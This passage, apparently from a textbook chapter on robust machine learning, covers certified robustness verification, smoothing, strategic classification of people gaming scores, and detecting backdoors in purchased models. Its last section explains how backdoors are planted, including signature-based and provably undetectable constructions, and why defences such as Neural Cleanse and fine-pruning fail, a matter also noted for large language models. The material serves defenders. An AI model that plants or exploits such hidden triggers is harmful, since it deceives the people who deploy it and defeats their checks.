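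The calculation takes only a few times as much computation as classifying the image once, but the ranges are often too wide. Suppose a second unit computes the positive part of $2a - 2b$, which lies between 0.2 and 1.0, and the network chooses "cat" if the first unit's output is larger than the second's. Both units are always positive, so the first output exceeds the second by exactly $b$, which is at least 0.1, and the answer is always "cat". Interval bound propagation ignores that both units depend on the same $a$ and $b$. It combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest of the second and gets $0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5$, so it can't certify the decision. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer.

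### Tighter bounds and complete search

A verifier can avoid this mistake by keeping a formula for each unit in terms of the inputs. In the example, it would subtract $2a-2b$ from $2a-b$ and find the correct minimum of 0.1.

This is harder for a unit whose weighted sum $z$ may be positive or negative, because its output then follows one formula below zero and another above it. The verifier therefore replaces the output with straight lines that lie above and below it, which is called a relaxation. For example, let $z$ range from −1 to 3, and let the score be

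$$\max(0, z) - \tfrac{1}{2}z + 0.1.$$

Its true minimum is 0.1, at $z = 0$. If the verifier uses the flat line 0 as the lower limit for $\max(0,z)$, it gets a minimum of −1.4 and fails. The line $z/2$ is also never above $\max(0,z)$, and using it gives exactly 0.1. Some verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of these lines automatically to get the best result.

When no choice of lines is good enough, the verifier can split the problem into cases. With $z$ below zero, the score is $-z/2 + 0.1$, and with $z$ above zero it is $z/2 + 0.1$. Neither case needs a relaxation, and both have a minimum of 0.1. A verifier that keeps splitting is complete, because it eventually either proves the decision safe or finds an input that changes it. Thirty undecided units give more than a billion cases. The verifier can skip most of them if the relaxation proves whole groups safe, but the worst-case time still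 grows exponentially with the number of units. This explains why verifying the adversarially trained network could use up all 1,000 seconds on each of ten images.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines relaxations with this kind of search. It won the latest annual competition, held in July 2026, with Vibecheck second and PyRAT third (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eleven teams entered 13 tools, compared with eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong one.

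The organisers had to change how they checked counterexamples because of rounding. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks with rounded numbers. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted limits, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to stay exactly within the limits. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can still depend on the software and hardware running the network, so a certificate with a tiny margin may not hold on every machine.

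### Training networks that can be certified

Networks are easier to certify if they are trained for it. Certified training calculates the worst scores that the bounds allow and adjusts the weights to improve them, whereas adversarial training uses only the worst change that an attack found. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that even simple intervals are good enough for certified training. The intervals can be very wide for an ordinary network, but a network trained with them learns weights that keep them narrow.

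Training with tighter relaxations usually gives worse results, probably because the training problem becomes harder to optimise. The best recent methods instead combine interval bounds with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues trained a network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gave the clean versions, and added a penalty based on interval bounds. A heavier penalty lowered accuracy on clean images, but too light a penalty left the network hard to certify. They verified the trained network with α,β-CROWN, so the certificates are sound even though the combined training objective guarantees nothing by itself.

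This kind of training greatly reduces accuracy. At a budget of 8 levels, the teacher classified 73.55% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the certified network only 53.69%.

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. If a two-class network's score can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance, a decision with score $s$ is safe within a radius of $|s|/K$. The number $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $K$ for the whole network. In an ordinary network, this product is usually far too large to be useful. Ten layers that could each double a distance give $K = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a score of 0.3 would be safe only within a radius of 0.0003.

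Designers avoid this by building layers that can't increase distances, so that $K$ is 1 and the radius is 0.3. *LipNeXt* by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Its training method keeps the matrices orthogonal with little extra computation, so it scaled to networks with 2 billion parameters. Certifying a decision requires running the network only once, with no chance of a sampling error.

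### What the best methods can certify

The table shows some of the best results from 2025 and 2026 comparisons. The best result at 8 levels in Melis and colleagues' comparison still comes from SortNet, an older network that limits how much its output can change when every colour value changes at once.

| Images | Largest change covered | Method | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
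| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels for each colour value | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels for each colour value | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 1 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
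| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 3 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68% | 29% |

A budget of 8 levels per colour value lets a CIFAR-10 image change by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, while a Euclidean budget of 0.14, spread evenly, moves each value by less than one level. At 8 levels, SortNet's certified accuracy is far below the 75% robust accuracy of the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard. Undiscovered attacks may account for part of this gap, but certifiable networks are also less accurate on unmodified images.

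Smoothing has improved considerably on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues achieved certified accuracies of 37% at a distance of 1 and 12% at a distance of 3. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 64%, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so that figure has a margin of error of about nine points. Each of their certificates also required running a diffusion model with 552 million parameters on 10,000 noisy copies of an image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than leading diffusion methods but certifies fewer ImageNet images.

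Smoothing also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.6% to 70%, 60% and 48% in three smoothed versions.

Claims of record results need care. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports the highest certified accuracy among the methods it compares, with 32.7% on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5, but Hedayatnia and colleagues had already reported 56% at that distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports very large gains on CIFAR-10. Its method replaces the network with a linear approximation near each image, so its figures are guarantees for the real network only if the approximation error is also bounded.

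### Certified mistakes

As with certificates against poisoning, a certified decision can be wrong. If a smoothed phishing detector labels 99% of the noisy copies of a fraudulent page "safe", then with noise of 0.5 that mistake has a certified radius of 1.16. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes because testers know the correct labels, but in live use nobody knows them in advance.

The company can still estimate how often its classifier will be right under attack. Suppose the classifier has a certified accuracy of 65% on 10,000 fresh test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the company can be 95% confident that at least 63.6% of future images would get the correct label under any attack within the budget. This assumes that the images, before any manipulation, are a random sample. The assumption fails if an attacker can choose which image to start from, because they will look for one among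 the 35% that lack a certified correct label.

A certificate still helps when the company receives only the altered image, as it does with altered training data. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the classifier would have given the original the same label. If the received image has no certificate, the company can't tell whether somebody attacked it or it was always a borderline case.

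### Changes outside the chosen distance

How a certificate measures distance matters as much as the size of the distance. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks that can change every feature by a given amount with certificates for a Euclidean distance of the same size, and notes that the certificates don't cover all those attacks. With 3,072 features, changing each by 0.25 gives a Euclidean distance of almost 14. If the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier changes 300 colour values by 100 levels each, the distance is 6.8, more than ten times the radius of 0.64.

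Researchers have responded by certifying other kinds of change. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) mentions extensions of smoothing to rotations, shifts and other transformations of an image. For rotations, the noise is a random angle instead of random colour values. If the angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 90% of the rotated copies get the same label, the same formula gives a radius of 12.8 degrees. But rotating a digital image requires estimating colours between pixels, so rotating an image twice gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by the total angle. The certificate has to account for this error.

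In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed a defence against patches, such as a sticker or a masked corner, that uses voting and needs no random noise. On an image 32 pixels wide, the classifier votes 32 times, each time using only a band of four neighbouring columns. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight bands, whatever it shows. If 25 bands vote for "bank logo" and 7 for "other", the patch can change the result to 17 against 15 at worst, so the decision stands. The drawback is that each vote uses only an eighth of the image.

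Text needs another method because adding a little noise to a word makes no sense. In 2019, Robin Jia and three colleagues used interval bound propagation to certify decisions against word substitutions. A language classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, so the researchers calculated intervals wide enough to include every permitted synonym and followed them through the network. If 20 words in a message each have five synonyms, the message has about 3.7 quadrillion possible versions, and one calculation covers them all. The calculation doesn't cover substitutes that are missing from the list of permitted synonyms or sentences that a spammer adds.

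Each of these certificates covers only its own kind of change, and a longer list of permitted changes usually makes certification harder.

### High dimension

Smoothing is particularly weak against attackers who can change every value a little, because the Euclidean distance of such a change grows with the size of the image. Changing every colour value by 4 levels produces a distance of 0.87 on a 32-by-32 image but 6.1 on a 224-by-224 one, twice the largest distance in the table. Other types of noise don't solve the problem. In 2020, Avrim Blum and three colleagues proved that to protect every possible classifier against a fixed change to each value, smoothing needs noise that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of values. A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32-by-32 one, so it would need about seven times as much noise.

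Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images can also tolerate more noise. Enlarging a picture sevenfold in each direction turns every original pixel into a block of 49. Averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of seven, so the enlarged picture is still recognisable with seven times as much noise. This exactly cancels the disadvantage of the larger size, but only if the larger picture contains no finer detail. When the class depends on small details, such as one letter in a web address, the extra noise may hide them. Interval methods and networks like SortNet can directly limit the effect of changes to every value, so Blum and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to them.

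### Valid certificates for a poisoned model

None of these methods checks where the classifier's weights came from. Khan and Abusaqer tested a digit classifier with a backdoor that makes it output 0 when an image contains a white 3-by-3 square. On a black background, adding the square moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 3. A clean image of a seven may have a certificate with a radius of 0.64, which is valid because the image with the square lies far outside that radius. If the square is added and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies of the resulting image as 0, that wrong decision also has a valid certificate with a radius of 0.64.

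Joint certificates for training data and inputs, like those of Rose and Oprea, can rule out such a backdoor if the changes to both stay within the certified limits. A certificate for the input alone would make the backdoor more reliable for the attacker, since small smudges or scanning errors could not stop it.

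## Classifying people who can change their own data

The attackers in the earlier examples wanted the classifier to make a mistake. People who apply for loans, jobs or benefits want a favourable decision, and many of them deserve one, but they also change their data. Before applying, someone may pay off a credit card, retake an exam or hide an asset. A classifier trained on data collected before people had a reason to make such changes may then perform badly. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict which pupils will do well. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

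### A game with a published rule

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The institution publishes a rule $f$, where $f(x)$ is 1 if the rule accepts a person with features $x$ and 0 if it rejects them. Each person then weighs the benefit of acceptance against the cost $c(x,x')$ of changing their features from $x$ to $x'$, and picks the best option:

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\,\big[f(x') - c(x,x')\big].$$

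Acceptance is worth 1, so nobody will change their features to get it if the change costs more than 1. The institution anticipates this and chooses the rule that will most often classify people correctly according to their original features.

Suppose a lender has found that applicants with a credit score of at least 600 repay and others don't. Ordinary training on past loans would set the bar at 600. But applicants will raise their scores by up to 40 points to be accepted, so the lender ends up accepting everyone who starts at 560 or above. If it raises the bar to 640, only applicants who start at 600 or above will reach it, so the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted.

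Adversarial training would not reliably find this bar. With a budget of 40 points, it would also guard against qualified applicants lowering their scores, which nobody has a reason to do. If scores are evenly spread, it would count the same number of errors for every bar between 560 and 640. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that in the strategic game, changes harm the institution only when unqualified people make them. Accepting a qualified person who changed their features is still a correct decision.

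The lender could work out the right bar because it knew the cost of a change. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible accuracy if the cost is "separable", meaning that changing $x$ to $x'$ costs $\max\{0,\,c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}$. The price of extra books is an example. For costs in general, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers lose by changing their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was inaccurate and there was little gaming.

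### Who pays for the higher bar

Raising the bar to 640 helps the lender, but qualified applicants between 600 and 639 now have to spend money or effort to get a loan that they used to get for nothing. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of this cost over all qualified people the social burden:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y = 1\Big].$$

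The table shows how it grows in the lender's case if the scores of qualified applicants are spread evenly from 600 to 800.

| Bar | Lowest original score accepted | Qualified applicants who must raise their scores | Average increase over all qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 560 | None | 0 points |
| 620 | 580 | 10% | 1 point |
| 640 | 600 | 20% | 4 points |

A bar of 620 shuts out half the range of unqualified applicants who would get in at 600, and imposes a quarter of the burden of a 640 bar. Milli and colleagues proved that any rule more accurate than the ordinary one under gaming also imposes a higher burden, provided that it takes people more money or effort to look like better prospects. They argue that institutions should often choose a rule between the two extremes. An aid organisation distributing help after a disaster, for example, has limited resources to lose to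 false claims, but the people who need its help are the least able to pay for a better application. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) shows how to make this choice during training, with a penalty that trades some accuracy for better social outcomes.

The burden may also be unequal. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, a higher cutoff adds more to the burden on Black borrowers. The scores are real, but the difficulty of gaining a point is assumed, and the data do not show how anyone responded to a change in the cutoff.

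Raising a score can be harder for one group than for another. Suppose members of group A can gain up to 40 points before the expense exceeds the value of a loan, and members of group B only 10, perhaps because they have no savings with which to pay down debt. The right bar is 640 for A and 610 for B, but the lender must use the same bar for everyone. If it chooses 625, it accepts unqualified members of A who started between 585 and 599, and rejects qualified members of B who started between 600 and 614. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018) proved in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that every sensible bar wrongly accepts only members of the group that can raise its scores more easily, and wrongly rejects only members of the other group.

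Hu and colleagues found that a subsidy meant to help group B can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender uses the highest bar that rejects no qualified applicant, which is 610. It then pays for credit counselling that lets members of B gain 30 points for the sacrifice that used to gain them 10, so it can raise the bar to 630. A member of B with a score of 620 used to pass without effort but now has to give up a third of what the loan is worth. Only the lender benefits, because it accepts fewer unqualified members of A.

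### Gaming or real improvement

The example so far assumes that raising a score does not make anyone more likely to repay, but sometimes it does. An applicant with a score of 580 who pays off an expensive debt and reaches 600 may have become a good borrower. A bar of 640 would deny this applicant the loan and remove one reason to pay off the debt. Another applicant might reach 600 by opening accounts they never use, without becoming more likely to repay.

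In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied when a rule can encourage useful effort. In their model, people divide a limited amount of effort among several activities, and the institution sees only the resulting features. If opening unused accounts raises a score as much as paying off debt, with less effort, no rule that rewards higher scores will lead applicants to pay off debt instead. If there is no such shortcut, a weighted sum of the features, with the right weights, is enough to encourage the useful activity.

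To choose the weights, the lender has to know which changes are useful. Suppose 95% of past borrowers with a savings account repaid, compared with 85% of those without one. Saving may have helped them repay, or careful people may be more likely both to save and to repay. Either way, the training data and the classifier would be the same. But if the lender starts to reward savings accounts, repayment will improve only in the first case.

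John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in 2020 that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a problem of causal inference, working out what would happen if people changed a feature. More data on past loans of the same kind would not show whether opening a savings account makes borrowers more likely to repay. The lender could instead offer a random half of its borrowers help with opening an account and compare how often the two halves repay.

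### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, the Colombian government began giving families a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, calculated from door-to-door interviews about their housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in urban areas. Local officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. From then on, far fewer families scored just above 47 than at or just below it.

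Camacho and Conover tested other explanations. They calculated the same score from three national household surveys, in which nobody could gain from a low score, and found no jump at 47. They also looked for municipalities where unusually many families interviewed in the same month gave almost identical answers. Of these families, 97% had scores below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever manipulated the scores had usually changed the answers and let the government's software calculate the result.

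Families may have lied to interviewers, and there were stories of people hiding assets and borrowing children. But Camacho and Conover focused on local politicians, who could win votes by getting more people into the programme. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and there were signs that it was smaller where more people read newspapers. Unlike in the lender's case, the person who changes the data is not the person who gets the benefit. A stricter cut-off would have excluded poor families with honest scores, while officials who knew the formula could have adjusted the answers to match. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) that Camacho and Conover later put the manipulation at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

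### A field test in Kenya

In the same report, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe what they believe was the first field test of a rule trained to anticipate manipulation. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded their phone use. Lenders in Kenya use similar apps to decide who gets small loans.

To measure the cost of faking each behaviour, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) paid participants in some weeks for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as sending texts in the evening. They assumed that changing a behaviour by $m$ units costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}cm^2$, so someone paid $\beta$ per unit does best to change it by $\beta/c$. In the appendix to their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, $c$ was about 0.035 US cents for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. A payment of one cent per text would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week,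 but one cent per call would produce only about two extra calls.

For a single behaviour, the robust rule minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \alpha - \beta\,(x + \beta/c)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x$ is what the person would do without a reward and $y$ is the right decision. Ordinary training leaves out the term $\beta/c$. If everyone's costs were the same, this term would be the same for everyone and the constant $\alpha$ could correct for it. The trouble is that people differ. In the 2020 analysis, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Putting less weight on easily faked behaviours reduces the errors that these differences cause.

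In the final stage of the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had, for example, a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an ordinary or a robust rule, and showed some of them the formula. They report that revealing the formula reduced the performance of ordinary rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and of robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The reduction for robust rules could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

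The robust rule was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary rule when the formula was secret. For income, the fitted model predicts a typical error of \$3.58 for the robust rule and \$3.57 for the ordinary one in that case. If the formula is public, the predicted errors are \$3.59 for the robust rule and \$3.88 for the ordinary one. A robust rule with costs estimated from hypothetical survey questions has a predicted error of \$3.64 when public, so a lender that can't run an experiment might get much of the benefit by asking people how they would respond.

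The experiment differed from real lending in that its rules set a payment instead of accepting or rejecting people, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The model also leaves out behaviour that really improves the outcome, so a lender can't use it to decide which changes to encourage.

### When the lender doesn't know the costs

Many methods still require the institution to know how hard it is for people to change their data, including a recent one in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025). If the lender sets the cutoff at 640 because it expects applicants to add 40 points, but they can add 50, it accepts unqualified people whose original scores were 590 to 599. If they can add only 30, it rejects qualified people whose original scores were 600 to 609. Changing data also gets easier as people exchange advice. Milli and colleagues mention self-published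 romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method for cases where the costs of changing one's data are uncertain and depend on the classification rule. The method did better than one that treated the initial costs as fixed, but it was tested only on 10,000 artificial examples. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that people calculate their best response.

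### Secret rules

Institutions such as lenders often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. But outsiders can learn a lot from which applications succeed, and *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people still try to improve their chances when they don't know the current rule. If they guess the rule wrong, the result can be worse for the lender than if they had known it.

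Suppose the lender sets a secret bar of 640, expecting qualified applicants to raise their scores to reach it, but applicants hear a rumour that the bar is 639. Those who start between 599 and 638 raise their scores only to 639, those already at 639 do nothing, and the lender rejects them all. With scores spread as before, the lender loses a fifth of its qualified applicants because the rumour is wrong by one point. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) proves more generally that a small difference between the real rule and the rule people think is in use can cause a very large increase in error. Methods that assume people know the rule can therefore fail badly if the institution hides it.

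### Repeated retraining

Another common response is to retrain whenever the data change. Suppose the lender starts with a bar of 600 and can later find out which applicants would have repaid. Everyone who started between 560 and 600 now reports exactly 600, and almost none of them are qualified, so retraining moves the bar to 601. Applicants then aim for 601, and the bar keeps rising. It stops at 620, because about half of the applicants who report exactly 620 are qualified, and rejecting them all would turn away as many good borrowers as bad ones. The lender still accepts unqualified people who started at 580 or above.

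Training may not keep the bar at the ideal 640, even if it starts there. Qualified applicants below 640 raise their scores to reach it, and unqualified ones don't try, so nobody reports a score between 600 and 639. A classifier trained on these reports can set its bar anywhere in that gap without misclassifying any of them. If training happens to set the bar at 620, unqualified applicants will start getting in again.

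Björkegren and colleagues similarly warn that retraining may never settle, or may settle on a worse rule than one chosen with people's responses in mind. Researchers study the wider problem as performative prediction, in which using a prediction rule changes the data it will be applied to. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction.

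### Checking claims and choosing features

A lender that relies on what applicants tell it can check their claims instead of raising the bar for everyone. It might get income figures directly from employers or a tax office, or audit a random sample of applications before paying out. Suppose a loan is worth $V$ to an applicant, a false claim costs nothing to make, and an applicant caught lying gets no loan and suffers a penalty worth $F$. If the lender audits a share $p$ of applications and always detects a lie, the expected gain from lying is

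$$(1-p)\,V - pF,$$

which is negative when $p$ is greater than $V/(V+F)$. For a loan worth \$400 to the applicant and a penalty of \$1,600, the lender has to audit just over 20% of applications. Honest applicants lose only the time it takes to produce documents, whereas a higher bar makes some of them pay to change their scores. But an applicant who doesn't know about the audits, or doesn't believe in them, may lie anyway.

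Audits don't help with changes that are real but uninformative, since the parents did buy the books and the unused bank accounts do exist. For these changes, the institution needs features that are hard to manipulate. A two-year payment record, for example, is harder to change than the balance on the day of the application. In the Kenyan experiment, people found it harder to change how much the length of their calls varied than to change the average length.

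However, features that people can't easily change also leave them less room to improve. An applicant whose finances have recovered may have to wait two years for the record to show it. These features may also still be harder for some people to change than for others, since a steady payment record is easier to keep with a steady income.

Whoever checks the data must also be independent of the people who might have changed it. In Colombia, a document check by the same municipal officials would have achieved little, but the central government could have sent its own interviewers back to a random sample of families on each side of the cut-off of 47. If officials had changed the answers, many families just below the cut-off would have scored higher the second time, while the scores of families just above it would have changed much less.

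## Accepting a classifier that someone else trained

Suppose the company buys its spam filter instead of training one. The supplier claims to have trained it on 100,000 honestly labelled messages, but the company receives only a file of weights. Someone at the supplier may have planted a backdoor, or the supplier may have trained on poisoned messages without knowing it. Without the training messages to check, the company has to inspect the filter, repair it, or get proof of how the supplier made it.

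### Testing on private data

The company can measure accuracy without trusting the supplier. It first computes a hash of the file so it will notice if anyone replaces the filter later. It then runs the filter on 10,000 of its own messages. The supplier must never have seen these messages, because it could have trained the filter on them. If the filter makes 100 mistakes, Hoeffding's inequality again puts its true error below about 2.4%.

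This test doesn't rule out a backdoor, because ordinary mail doesn't contain the trigger. The company could add possible triggers to spam and see which messages get through. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, trying each word on 100 spam messages takes 5 million classifications, which a simple filter can do in minutes. But there are about 1.25 billion pairs of words and 21 trillion sets of three. If the trigger works only when several words occur together, the company needs a way to narrow the search.

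### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses the model's gradients to guide the search. For each class $t$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\,t\big) + \lambda \sum_j m_j$$

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where $m$ is 0, the image $x$ is unchanged, and where $m$ is 1, the pattern $p$ replaces the image. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and a larger $\lambda$ favours smaller patches.

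If a backdoor leads to one class, a much smaller patch should be enough to produce that class than any other. In Khan and Abusaqer's backdoored digit classifiers, nine white pixels were enough to produce class 0. Suppose the search finds that patch and needs 60 to 100 pixels for every other digit, and that the median over all ten classes is 80 pixels, with a median distance from it of 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by about 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of 14.8 pixels. Class 0 is then 71 pixels, or 4.8 units, below the median, and Neural Cleanse flags any class more than 2 units below as suspicious.

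The method assumes that the trigger is small and that the model has enough classes to compare. A spam filter has only two classes, and two numbers are always equally far from their median, so neither can stand out. The company would have to compare the patch sizes with those for filters it trusts. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that triggers spread faintly over a whole image are also hard to find.

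The largest public trial of such methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From 2020, research teams built detectors, and NIST tested them on a mixture of clean and tampered models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger, though it requires a lot of computation. But detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took considerable work. The report calls the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

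Models that nobody has tampered with can also contain triggers. For example, one clean image classifier performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. A reconstructed trigger is therefore weak evidence that the supplier cheated. It is still a good reason to reject or repair the model, since an attacker can exploit a natural weakness too.

### Training a detector for tampered models

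The company could also train a second classifier to recognize tampered models by their weights, using 500 clean filters and 500 with backdoors that it trains itself as examples. Reese and colleagues report that this kind of analysis is fast and works best on small models when such a reference set is available. It is much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out statistically.

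The detector will recognise the supplier's backdoor only if it resembles those in the reference set. The clean filters in that set must also resemble what an honest supplier would have made, or the detector may react to a harmless difference in training. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. If one filter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the detector catches 90% of those but flags 5% of clean filters, fewer than 2% of the filters it flags have a backdoor.

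With a linear filter, the company can sort the words by weight and read the list. In the earlier example, the footer needed a weight below −4 to get typical spam through, which would put it near the end of the list. Legitimate words, such as the company's product names, may be there too, so someone has to judge each one. A footer of ten words with weights of −0.4 each would have the same effect, but none of those words would stand out in the list.

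### Pruning and retraining

The company could also try to remove a backdoor by training the filter further on its own trusted mail. For a linear filter this may do nothing, because mail without the footer leaves the footer's weight unchanged. A penalty on large weights would shrink it, but if the penalty removes 0.01% at each step, halving the weight takes about 6,900 steps.

Pruning works better here. If the company's mail uses only 49,000 of the 50,000 words, the company can set the weights of the other 1,000 to zero. This removes the footer's effect without changing any decision on the mail the company checked. Pruning doesn't help if the trigger consists of words that occur in ordinary mail.

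Fine-pruning applies the same idea to neural networks. The company runs clean inputs through the network, removes the parts that stay inactive, and trains the rest on clean data to recover any lost accuracy. This assumes that the backdoor is in parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't activate. Eggen and colleagues tested fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and three other defences on image classifiers that they had backdoored by altering the weights after training. None of the five removed the backdoor without making the classifier unusable.

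Reese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the TrojAI tests. Repair can reduce the threat, but nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, and a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better inspections might solve some of these problems, but there are theoretical limits to what they can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that orders a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier adds a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the requested amount, and sells this service to applicants.

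The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a signature check to the classifier. If the minor details of an application contain a valid signature for the rest of it, the check overrides the normal decision. Without the key, the bank has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. If the bank had to guess a 128-bit code and made a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe, it would cover about a trillionth of the possibilities.

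Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can tamper with any classifier in this way, and that no efficient test can then find even one input on which the original and tampered versions disagree. An efficient test is one whose computing time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this assumption, which nobody has proved.

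Eggen and colleagues point out that if the bank has the weights, it could easily find the signature check by inspecting them, although it still couldn't produce an input that passes the check. The second construction in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper withstands this inspection, but only for training methods that fill a network's first layer with random numbers, leave them fixed, and train only what comes after. A dishonest supplier follows the procedure exactly, on the customer's own data, except that it draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honest network, even with all the weights and training data.

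That proof covers two kinds of neural network with a single hidden layer. For the first, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for codes meant to resist quantum computers. For the second, it assumes that a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network is hard to find.

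If the assumptions hold, the result also means that no efficient verifier can certify that honest networks of these kinds resist small changes. Such a verifier would expose the tampered networks, for which the same claim is false.

This doesn't mean that common models contain backdoors. The second proof doesn't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, or the company's linear filter. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, whatever random numbers the training starts from, so the supplier has no random choice in which to hide a backdoor.

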